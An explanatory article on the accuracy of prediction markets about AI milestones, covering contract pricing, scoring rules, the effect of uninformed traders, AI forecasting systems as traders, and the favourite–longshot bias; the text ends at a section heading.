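# How accurate prediction markets are on AI capability milestones when their traders know little

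## How a market on an AI milestone works and how its accuracy is measured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Observers therefore read a price of 30 cents as roughly a 30% chance that the event will happen. The case for trusting such prices goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. According to Asterisk (2026), a group of scholars including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman claimed in 2007 that prediction markets could greatly improve decisions in government and business.

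People now use prediction markets to bet on AI capability milestones, such as a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), a medal in a contest, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as smart as a person. Journalists quote the prices as forecasts. Their accuracy depends a good deal on who is trading. An informed trader has knowledge or analysis that would move the price towards the true probability. An uninformed trader's bets add no information to the price and can push it the wrong way.

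Most measurements of prediction market accuracy come from markets on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, and far fewer concern AI questions. Some of the best-known AI forecasts come from forecasting crowds, whose members state probabilities but don't trade. Findings from one of these settings may not carry over to another.

### From purchase to payout

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, and winning a gold medal there became a popular test of machine reasoning. Kalshi, an American exchange, listed a contract titled *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* Yes would pay if an AI won a gold medal before 1 January 2026. Kalshi would rely on the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets for the outcome.

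At one point Yes cost 30 cents, so 100 contracts cost $30. A ruling of Yes would have paid the buyer $100, a return of 233%, and a ruling of No would have paid nothing. The person on the other side of the trade in effect paid 70 cents for each No contract and would have collected $1 for each if the medal was not won. Either could have sold at the going price before the ruling.

Suppose a mathematician who follows the field thinks the true chance is 45%. A Yes contract is then worth 45 cents to her on average, so she buys at 30 cents, and her buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price. She stops when the price reaches 45 cents, or when she runs out of money or is unwilling to risk more. Trades like hers bring knowledge into the price, but a trader who is confident and wrong can move it just as easily.

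The payout depends on the resolution, the ruling on whether the event happened under the written rules. At Kalshi, a staff member makes this ruling, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket, the other large exchange, leaves it to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on a vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners.

A market's price depends on the exact wording of its question. Polymarket's IMO contract drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page that displays Polymarket trades. The contract would pay Yes if either the IMO Grand Challenge or a prize competition called the AIMO showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The play-money site Manifold had a looser test. Its market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required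 only a gold-level score that reliable publications reported within a month, and it stood at 43% with 329 traders. AI systems did reach a gold-medal result at the 2025 contest, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* analyses, but the latest trades that Struct lists on the Polymarket contract put Yes at a tenth of a cent. The most likely explanation is that traders expected neither organisation to certify a win.

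### How each platform arrives at a number

Polymarket and Kalshi run real-money order books, in which participants trade with one another rather than against the house. On Polymarket, a trader submits an order that states the answer, the number of contracts, the price, and whether she is buying or selling (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*). If her order waits to be matched, she is the maker, and whoever accepts it is the taker.

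Buyers and sellers rarely quote the same price, so the probability a market displays is a convention. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered a contract on a figure between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. This is not a capability milestone, but the arithmetic is the same. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost 105.6 cents for a guaranteed payout of $1. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed a probability of 65.5%, the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. A trader who put the true chance at 64% or 67% had no reason to buy either Yes or No at those prices.

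An order book also needs somebody willing to take the other side. Manifold gets round this with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of shares and always quotes a price. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the method with a small example, in dollars for simplicity:

1. The pool holds 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares. The program computes the probability as the NO shares divided by all the shares, so 2/5, or 40%.
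2. A trader bets $1 on YES. The program converts the dollar into one YES share and one NO share, which costs it nothing because exactly one of the pair will pay a dollar. The pool now holds 4 YES and 3 NO.
3. The program must keep the product of the two numbers at its starting value, 3 × 2 = 6. With 3 NO shares it can keep only 2 YES shares, so it hands the other 2 to the trader.
4. The pool holds 2 YES and 3 NO, and the probability is 3/5, or 60%.

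The trader's one dollar has moved the forecast by twenty percentage points and bought shares at 50 cents each, midway between the old and new prices. A larger pool makes the move smaller. With 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same dollar would have moved the probability from 40% to about 40.2%. In March 2022, Manifold adopted a weighted version of this formula for yes-or-no markets. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains that the weights come from the starting probability that the market's creator chooses.

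Metaculus users submit probabilities without staking anything, so the site is not a market. It combines their forecasts into a median that takes account of when they made them. Metaculus staff also describe a second aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0 or 100% to offset known human biases. A badly informed person can gain influence on an exchange by betting more, but feeling more certain does not give him extra weight in a median.

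### Three kinds of AI question

Many AI contracts ask which company or model will lead a ranking on a certain date. The usual ranking is Arena, formerly the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In one such market, Kalshi's terms set the check for 10 a.m. Eastern time and break ties by Arena score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. For 31 December 2026 Polymarket checks at noon instead, and its last tie-break is the alphabetical order of the companies, according to the commercial comparison site DeFi Rate. On 14 August 2026 Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance of finishing the year on top, OpenAI's ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%, according to the Brazilian outlet Lance! (*Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026*, 2026).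 Kalshi (2024) also filed terms with the American derivatives regulator for a contract on how many Arena points would separate OpenAI's best model from Google's.

Asterisk objects to using contracts on leaderboard rankings as a source of information because AI experts do not consider a popularity vote a credible measure of capability. The price of such a contract may predict the leaderboard perfectly and still show little about what the models can do.

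Other contracts depend on whether an AI reaches a stated result by a deadline. Examples are the IMO contracts and a Polymarket contract on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. The Polymarket contract resolves to Yes if a leading model scores at least 90% by the end of 2026. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* shows 189 traders and $58,279 in volume. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 of the benchmark. The contract's rule refers to the "FrontierMath Exam" without naming a tier and relies first on Epoch AI's information, so a trader who believed the announcement still had to judge whether it satisfied the rule.

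The broadest questions are about when AGI will arrive. Exchanges split such a question into yes-or-no contracts with different deadlines. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of Kalshi's contracts by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, shows 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. An announcement by OpenAI settles these contracts. A companion listing, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, shows 64% for before 2029 and 73% for before 2031. Any company's official announcement settles those, as long as it claims AGI outright and not just "near-AGI". Neither rule requires anyone to test a system. The Information reported that traders on Manifold, whose question was about AGI itself rather than an announcement, thought it equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

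### Where the money goes

Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $53 billion of trades in July 2026, more than twice the May figure, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited in WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). Kalshi has since overtaken Polymarket in monthly volume, according to Reuters, cited in Coin Insider's *Polymarket Confirms Job Cuts as Kalshi Piles On the Pressure* (2026).

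Very little of this money is bet on technology. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and Asterisk later estimated Kalshi's share at roughly 90%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give the most detailed breakdown, sorting $23.67 billion of Polymarket purchases between November 2022 and March 2026 by topic. They counted each trade once, at the price the buyer paid, so their totals are smaller than if they had used the one-dollar face value.

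| Category | Amount paid | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | $8.72 billion | 36.8% |
| Politics | $6.74 billion | 28.5% |
| Crypto | $5.97 billion | 25.2% |
| Culture | $1.01 billion | 4.3% |
| Finance | $806.1 million | 3.4% |
| Tech | $260.2 million | 1.1% |
| Weather | $155.5 million | 0.7% |

AI is only part of the Tech row. The row's $260.2 million was spread over 4,308 contracts, an average of about $60,000 each, compared with about $225,000 for a contract on politics. The FrontierMath contract is close to the Tech average. The money is concentrated in markets on which AI will rank first, such as Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of 2026, which had passed $8.72 million by mid-August. In any measurement of bias across prediction markets as a whole, the great majority of the money was therefore bet on something other than AI.

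### Scoring the forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, a researcher collects all the contracts that traded at around 10 cents and counts how many paid out. If the market is well calibrated, about one in ten should have. She then does the same at 20 cents, 30 cents and so on. On today's exchanges, the notable departures from calibration occur at very low and very high prices.

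Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the individual cases. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

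If ten contracts trade at 10 cents and one pays, each of the nine losers contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and the winner contributes 0.9² = 0.81. These sum to 0.90, and averaging over the ten contracts gives a Brier score of 0.09. Calibration is perfect, because the price implied one success in ten and one in ten succeeded. A forecaster who had given 100% to the winner and 0% to the rest would also have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a Brier score of 0, so the difference between the two scores is due entirely to discrimination.

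Ten contracts are far too few to establish calibration. Even if each had a 10% chance of paying out and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 35% probability that none paid out and a 39% probability that exactly one did. The exchanges have only dozens of AI contracts, which seriously limits what anyone can conclude from them.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the usual measure for questions whose answer is a number or a date. The forecaster gives a probability distribution, which implies a probability that the answer is at or below any given value. The CRPS is in effect the average Brier score over all the yes-or-no questions of the form "by this date?", so a forecast that misses by a year scores better than one that misses by ten. Kalshi's AGI ladder gives a coarse version. If OpenAI announced AGI in 2029, the three rungs at 15%, 26% and 44% would resolve No, No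 and Yes, with squared errors of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.31 and an average of 0.13.

A low Brier score can come from easy questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says probability p every time expects a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.01 at 1%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Suppose a ranking market has a contract for each of twenty companies that might top Arena, and someone who has never heard of any of them assigns 5% to each. One contract resolves Yes, the other nineteen resolve No, and the average Brier score is 0.0475. Experts forecasting truly uncertain milestones could not expect a score that low.

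The platforms' own publicity tends to use an even cruder measure, the hit rate, which is the share of favourites that won. UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* reports, citing The Hill, that Kalshi claimed to have called 98% of the decided races correctly after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison replied that races with early results may be easier to forecast, and that many had been fairly predictable before voting day. The hit rate also ignores prices. If traders had priced every favourite at 55 cents and every favourite had won, the hit rate would have been 100%, but the Brier score would have been 0.20 and calibration would have been poor.

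A forecast's score depends on when it is measured as much as on how hard the question is. WVXU reported that Kalshi's traders gave Sherrod Brown, the eventual winner of Ohio's Senate race, a 51.1% chance on 10 September and 70.3% on 1 November. The forecast scores 0.24 on the earlier date and 0.09 on the later one. Metaculus deals with this by averaging the score over the life of a question, so a forecast that stood for two weeks counts twice as much as one that stood for one week.

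Scores therefore rank forecasters only when they answered the same questions at the same time, which is hard to arrange. Asterisk scored Kalshi and Polymarket prices at 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, but found too few shared questions to compare them with Manifold or Metaculus. It concluded that the operators have not yet shown that their markets are more accurate than earlier forecasting methods, although Polymarket's chief executive has called his exchange "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now".

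## When traders who know little move a price away from the truth

A price can stay accurate even when most of the people trading know very little. How much harm they do depends on whether their mistakes resemble one another and on who else is in the market. Take a contract on whether an AI will reach a certain benchmark score by December, and suppose the true probability is 5%. There are four cases to separate:

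- The uninformed traders make unrelated mistakes. Some overpay for Yes, others overpay for No, and the price stays near 5 cents.
- They make the same mistake, perhaps because they have all read the same excited news, and their money pushes the price up.
- Somebody knows that 5 cents is right but lacks the money to bring the price there, or finds the likely profit too small to be worth the trouble.
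- Nobody knows, so nobody has a reason to trade the price towards 5 cents.

The theory behind these cases applies to any subject, but almost all the measurements below come from contracts on things other than AI.

### How beliefs become a price

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked why anyone should read the price of a contract as a probability. He assumed that traders care only about their average winnings, stake their whole budget, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. The simplest version gives everyone $100. Let the price of Yes be p dollars. A trader who thinks the chance is higher than p buys 100/p Yes contracts, and one who thinks it is lower buys 100/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so if S is the share of traders who buy Yes:

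S/p = (1 − S)/(1 − p), which gives S = p.

A price of 10 cents therefore means that 10% of traders put the chance above 10% and 90% put it below. The average belief could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. It is near 1% if the Yes buyers believe barely more than 10% and everyone else believes 0% (0.1 × 0.1), and near 19% if the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else believes barely less than 10% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). In general, at a price of p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p², so at 50 cents it lies between 25% and 75%. Manski showed that the result still holds if traders shift their beliefs part of the way towards the price they see.

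Few people bet their whole budget whenever they disagree with a price. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them and they become more cautious as the stake grows. At price p, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability of Yes is q buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) Yes contracts, where a negative number means she takes the other side. Purchases and sales balance when p equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found similar prices for other levels of caution, typically within a percentage point of the average when beliefs were spread over a ten-point range. The gaps were larger when traders disagreed more widely and when prices were close to 0 or $1.

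Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper something of a red herring, because advocates of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal the average belief. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why a price should predict well if many of the traders' beliefs are poor.

Suppose informed traders hold 80% of the money and correctly put the chance of an event at 5%. Traders who know nothing about the subject hold the other 20% and put it at 50%. With logarithmic utility, the price is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 cents. If the informed traders instead correctly put the chance at 95%, the price is 86 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the prices would be 20 and 80 cents, because the uninformed traders would stake all their money.

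If the true chance were 50%, the same uninformed traders would not distort the price. They price unlikely events too high and likely events too low, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. The error can be hard to see in a market's accuracy score. Pricing a 5% event at 14 cents adds only about 0.008 to the expected Brier score, but someone who buys Yes at that price loses 64% of her stake on average.

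### Errors that cancel and errors that lean one way

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) presents a model in which the error in a price is the average error of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. In the example above, the traders who commit 20% of the money are wrong by 45 points and the rest are right, so the price is wrong by 9 points. The number of uninformed traders affects the price only through the money they commit.

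Traders' errors cancel only if the money bet on overestimates balances the money bet on underestimates. This is plausible for an event with a true chance of 50%, where one person guesses 40% and another guesses 60%. It is much less plausible at 5%, because guesses can be at most five points too low but up to 95 points too high, so uninformed guesses will tend to be too high. Many milestone contracts trade at low prices, where errors are least likely to cancel.

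Wolfers and Zitzewitz also considered people who bet for entertainment. If these people roughly agree on the right price and want to lose little money, they trade near that price and do little harm. If one side is more attractive, as when fans want to bet on the Red Sox, the market needs other traders to take the less popular side. An AI milestone may well have a popular side, since betting that a machine will win a medal is more exciting than betting that it won't.

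The best evidence that traders lean the same way comes from Kalshi. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets. They compared "single-name" contracts, which concern a particular person or company, with "broad-based" contracts on subjects such as inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. Kalshi records which side the taker bought and how each contract settled, so Bartlett and O'Hara could calculate what the maker gained or lost on every trade.

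Edelstein (2026) found in *Study's Finding* that takers in the single-name markets bought Yes about 61% of the time, while Yes won about 32% of the time. Yes contracts in these markets also paid out less often than their prices implied at every price level, unlike in the usual favourite–longshot bias, where contracts in the middle of the range are priced about right. This is stronger evidence that takers overpaid than the gap between 61% and 32%, because a Yes contract that costs 20 cents and wins 32% of the time is a bargain.

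Makers took the other side of these bets and won on 63.4% of contracts. They gained 16.34 cents on average when they won and lost 23.13 cents when they lost, for a net profit of 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets. Every cent a maker gains comes from a taker, so the average taker of a single-name contract overpaid by about 2 cents before fees. That average error is modest, but some takers were well informed and made money, so the optimists must have lost more than 2 cents per contract.

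One of the best-informed groups of takers came from a university fraternity. They traded Kalshi's contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, a market in which 888,006 contracts changed hands in the final week. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and a few other members bought No. Their trades outweighed other traders' optimism and pushed the price of Yes from about 70 cents to 30. The contract settled at No.

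A contract on whether Anthropic's model will lead a ranking is single-name by Bartlett and O'Hara's definition because it concerns a particular company, while a contract on whether any AI will win a medal is not. It is reasonable to expect some of the same optimism about Yes in both, but this is an inference from how people bet on celebrities and companies in general.

The excess optimism isn't confined to beginners either. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots among accounts at every level of experience.

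### Why uninformed money can attract informed money

If uninformed traders push a contract from 5 cents to 14, anyone who knows better can profit by trading against them. Many economists therefore expect uninformed money to make prices more accurate in the long run. Asterisk describes the usual belief that more bettors make markets more accurate.

Albert Kyle's 1985 model has one informed trader, noise traders who place random orders, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing only the combined total of orders. If the amount of noise doubles, the informed trader can bet twice as much without revealing more of what she knows, and her expected profit doubles. In the basic version of the model, the final price is exactly as accurate as before, because her larger bets offset the extra noise. More noise improves accuracy only if the higher profit leads more people to become informed or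 leads her to do more research.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea later applied this reasoning to manipulators, who want to push a price towards a target. If other traders don't know the target, a manipulator is one more source of noise. The profit from betting against the manipulator can pay for enough extra research to make the price more accurate on average.

The argument holds only if somebody can find out the truth, has enough money to act on it, and expects to earn more than the research costs. Suppose a specialist knows that the contract priced at 14 cents has a 5% chance of paying out. A No contract costs her 86 cents and is worth 95 cents on average. If she spends $1,000, she can expect to make about $105, with a 5% chance of losing the full $1,000. That is a good bet if she already knows the answer, but poor pay if she must spend a week reading technical papers to find it. In a small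 market, she also can't bet much more without moving the price against herself.

Informed traders can also gain influence gradually, because uninformed traders lose money to them. If the traders in the example with logarithmic utility have $100 in total, of which the uninformed hold $20, the uninformed spend $8.37 on Yes at 14 cents. If the event doesn't happen, they have $11.63 left, and the next similar contract trades at about 10 cents. After a second failure, the price falls to about 8 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested for this reason that a wealth-weighted average of beliefs may predict better than a simple one. But the correction requires many contracts to settle in succession and no new uninformed money to enter. A daily market on the price of Bitcoin settles hundreds of times a year, whereas a contract on AGI before 2030 settles once.

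### When a few large traders outweigh the rest

Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed in 1992 that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, even when the average participant is biased. Economists call this the marginal-trader hypothesis. They proposed it to explain why the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, predicted elections well with an unrepresentative set of traders.

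Crane and Strumpf tested it with records that Kalshi gave them of its election markets between 4 October and 5 November 2024. They sorted the traders by how many trades each had made:

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
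| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

People who traded only once placed 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. They had almost no effect on the price because they supplied a thousandth of the trading volume. Crane and Strumpf also compared each trader's bets with how the trader's home area voted. One-time traders from Republican areas put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican outcomes than those from Democratic areas did. This difference disappeared among people who had made more than 100 trades.

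Prices on Kalshi and three other markets without a tight betting limit had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 for the national race, better than the 0.241 to 0.252 of the three leading models based on polls. This gives the hypothesis some support, but less than it appears to, because the results in the national race and the swing states were closely related. The heaviest traders and the price both favoured Donald Trump, so when he won, the traders were largely right about one thing rather than dozens of separate things.

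The same research gives two examples of informed traders failing to correct a price. PredictIt limits each person to $850 per contract, so someone who spots a large error can bet only a little against it. Its Brier score for the 2024 national race was 0.219, worse than the markets without such a limit but better than the polling models. In 2016, registered Democrats on PredictIt put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%, so party loyalty visibly affected the betting.

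The other example had no such betting limit. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House seats, which drew less than $250,000 in total, or roughly $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192 on these races and Kalshi's prices scored 0.241 (lower is better), so a trader who followed the model would have made money. Apparently too few traders did so to correct the prices. The average Tech contract on Polymarket draws about $60,000, which is far closer to the amount traded on a House seat than to the more than $250 million that Kalshi alone handled on the presidency.

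Even large profits don't always attract large trading firms. Bartlett and O'Hara cite reporting that Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading had stayed out of Kalshi during the study period, partly because they had no other instrument for hedging positions held until settlement. Kalshi said big institutional market makers accounted for only about 5% of matched bids, with more than 2,000 smaller makers supplying the rest. This may help explain why betting against optimists is still profitable.

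### Who profits on Polymarket

In any large group of traders, some will profit by luck, so a profit doesn't prove that a trader knew something. Roberto Gomez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate luck from knowledge in a working paper of April 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. They used Polymarket's complete trading record for 2023–2025, which covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. For each account, they kept the events, contracts, sizes, prices and timing of the bets and randomised only whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and checked whether the account's real profit was higher than nearly all of the randomised ones.

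By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Another 29% made money without showing skill, and the rest, apart from a few market makers, lost money. The skilled winners' trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram wrote in a summary for City AM, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, that about 3% of accounts produce most of the movement towards the right price. Most of the trading volume comes from the majority, who don't make prices more accurate and whose losses pay the skilled minority.

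The figure of 3.14% is weak evidence of skill on its own. The test calls an account skilled if chance would produce its result less than one time in twenty, so up to 5% of accounts could pass even if everyone bet at random. A second test is more convincing. When the researchers divided the events at random into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set also looked skilled in the other. The equivalent figure for mutual fund managers is about 10%.

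Nechepurenko objects that the test pools subjects where people get their information in very different ways. It counts an account that prices basketball games well as skilled, just like one that trades on political secrets. Since so little of the money on Polymarket goes into Tech contracts, most of these accounts were probably classified as skilled for their trades on other subjects. They could still correct crude errors in an AI contract, such as a set of prices that adds up to far more than a dollar, but they may not know whether a model is about to pass FrontierMath.

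The test also leaves out people who bet on a single event, because it requires bets on at least ten. An employee who knows that her company will release a model next week could be the best-informed person in a market and still not be counted as skilled. Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to flag 1,950 accounts as possible insiders, based on signs such as a new account that bet heavily on one event and then stopped trading. Nobody has established how often that rule is right.

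Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades, worth $67 billion, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Reports differ on how many people lost money. The Edge Singapore reports that about 69% of traders have lost money since 2022, while *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) puts the share of users in profit at about 40%.

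Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available. This suggests that many winners profit by waiting for impatient traders to accept their offers. A trader who offers Yes to optimists at 14 cents when the true chance is 5% helps accuracy, because without her offer the optimists would push the price higher. But she may know only that people tend to overpay for Yes. She can profit from that without studying the event, and her offers won't bring the price all the way down to 5 cents. Akey and colleagues also found that traders' results persisted only modestly from month to month, though they thought this might be due to how their sample was selected.

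Bookmakers often restrict customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* argues that this makes the site attractive to quantitative traders as amateur money grows, which is what the theory of informed money would predict. However, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that markets with more "toxic" order flow, a measure based on how one-sided the trading is, had higher (worse) Brier scores. One might expect the opposite if one-sided trading always came from informed people. Perhaps crowds of uninformed traders also bet on one side, or perhaps uncertain questions attract this kind of trading and are also harder to forecast.

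### When nobody is informed

On some AI questions, people have information that the price doesn't reflect. Staff at an AI company may have seen an unreleased model's benchmark scores, and a careful reader may notice that a contract's rules exclude the result everyone expects. But on a question about AGI in the 2030s, the most important facts may not exist yet. Researchers know more than the public about how current systems work, but that doesn't mean any of them knows the probability.

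Even when traders know little, the market price is the wealth-weighted average of their guesses if they have logarithmic utility. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain that for this average to be a good forecast, each trader must have a private clue that is noisy but right on average, so that combining many clues removes the noise. If everyone has read the same few articles, there are few independent clues to combine. The market might still be large, with a stable price and a narrow gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, but none of this would show that the price was right.

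Trading results also don't easily show which traders deserve more influence. By the Gomez-Cram test, accounts that were lucky rather than skilled took about 69% of all gains on Polymarket. Skill can show over thousands of short-lived contracts, but there are only a handful of AGI contracts, and they won't settle for years. A trader may come to them with money he made by betting well on football or getting lucky with cryptocurrency, and his opinion about AGI will count in proportion to his money.

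### Whether AI traders supply the missing knowledge

Automated trading is already common. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) reports that many of Polymarket's big winners appear to be professionals who place thousands or even millions of bets automatically. Their winnings don't show that the programs can forecast events, because a program can also profit from speed or from inconsistent prices. A newer possibility is that language models can research a question and produce their own forecast.

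Early in 2026, Arcada Labs gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days in a test called Prediction Arena, the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8% of their starting money. They lost less on Polymarket, where the test was shorter. Grace Li, a co-founder of Arcada Labs, thought the models might have done better on Polymarket because they could trade in any market there, whereas on Kalshi they began with a fixed set of 26. A human expert also does better when she can skip questions she knows nothing about. Li said that one model, Opus 4.6, had made some very good trades in later internal runs.

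By July, however, the founder of Preseen was claiming in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such systems usually combine a leading language model with a program that guides it through lengthy research. Nobody appears to have audited the claimed profit, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it publicly.

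Preseen's results in open competition are good but uneven. Its system came third, behind two humans, in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament of about fifty questions, and it beat every human in a Metaculus contest on finance. Partway through the summer tournament, however, it was in 40th place. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the best humans and the best AI systems were too close to say which were better. That is compatible with both the losses in Prediction Arena, where the models were not specialised forecasting systems, and some large profits, since Preseen could choose where to bet.

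The founder said he couldn't repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar systems were competing for the rest. If this is true, AI traders have already corrected many of the errors that humans were too few or too busy to correct. They could do the same for small AI contracts. A forecast from FutureSearch, another company, took five minutes and cost $8. The specialist in the earlier example had little reason to spend a week working for an expected profit of $105, but she might pay $8 for a forecast.

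Cheap research helps much less when the answer can't be found. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar probabilities, 7% and 8.8%, that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and a human forecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring at best, since systems built on similar models and reading the same websites may make the same mistakes. In that case, if many such systems traded, their errors would add up instead of cancelling. The two companies' systems also put the chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, doubted that the systems' record on elections and wars carried over to such a question.

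## The favourite–longshot bias and its size on today's exchanges

In 1949 Richard Griffith published a study of American horse-race bettors that became an early reference for the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bets on outsiders to return less per dollar than bets on favourites. Researchers have since found the same pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket, but its size depends heavily on how they average the results.

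The bias is a pattern in returns. If a contract costs p and pays y, the return on each dollar spent is

r = (y − p)/p.

A trader who pays 5 cents for a contract worth $1 if an event happens gains 1,900% if it does and loses 100% if it doesn't. Suppose that buyers at this price lose 20% of their money on average. Their contracts then pay out 4 cents on average, so 4% of them win. A journalist who reads the price as a 5% chance is therefore wrong by only one percentage point.

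The traders on the other side pay 95 cents for No and win 96% of the time, which earns them about 1.1%. The same one-cent error causes a large loss for Yes buyers and a tiny gain for No buyers, because one cent is a fifth of the cheap contract's price but only about a hundredth of the expensive one's. The error in percentage points is therefore the measure to use for forecasting, and the return is the one to use for betting. The return also matters to a forecaster whose decision depends on whether the chance of a remote danger is 1% or 3%.

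### Why longshots might cost too much

The bias may arise because people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, an explanation that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe trace to Griffith. If it is right, prices should be wrong in the same direction on every subject, most noticeably at the smallest and largest probabilities.

Alternatively, bettors may judge the chances correctly but pay extra for a small chance of a large win, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. Martin Weitzman proposed a version of this explanation in 1965 and Mukhtar Ali another in 1977. If it is right, some traders should keep buying longshots and bear most of the losses. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers argued in 2010 that the central question about the bias was whether it came from misjudgement or from a taste for risk.

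The bias can also arise simply because people disagree, an idea that also goes back to Ali. The price of a longshot may reflect the beliefs of the few people most eager to buy it, even if most people judge its chances well. The wealth-weighted mixture of informed and uninformed beliefs, which priced a 5% event at 14 cents, works in a similar way. The eager buyers may differ from contract to contract, so all kinds of traders could lose money on longshots.

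In 2010, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen offered an explanation of the bias that doesn't assume bettors misjudge chances or enjoy risk. It applies to pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share the pool of stakes. Suppose two horses seem equally good, and each bettor has an independent private tip that is right 60% of the time. If six of ten bettors back the first horse, their tips together imply that it has a 69% chance of winning. If sixty of a hundred back it, the tips imply a chance above 99.9%. The odds are the same in both cases because they depend only on the share of the money. They therefore understate the favourite's chance, and the error grows with the number of bettors who have private tips.

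Poor tips can reverse the result. If each tip were right only 52% of the time, an outcome backed by six bettors out of ten would have a 54% chance, and the odds would overstate it. Traders on an exchange can see the price before they bet and trade against it, so this mechanism should be weaker there than in a betting pool.

### What buyers lose on Kalshi

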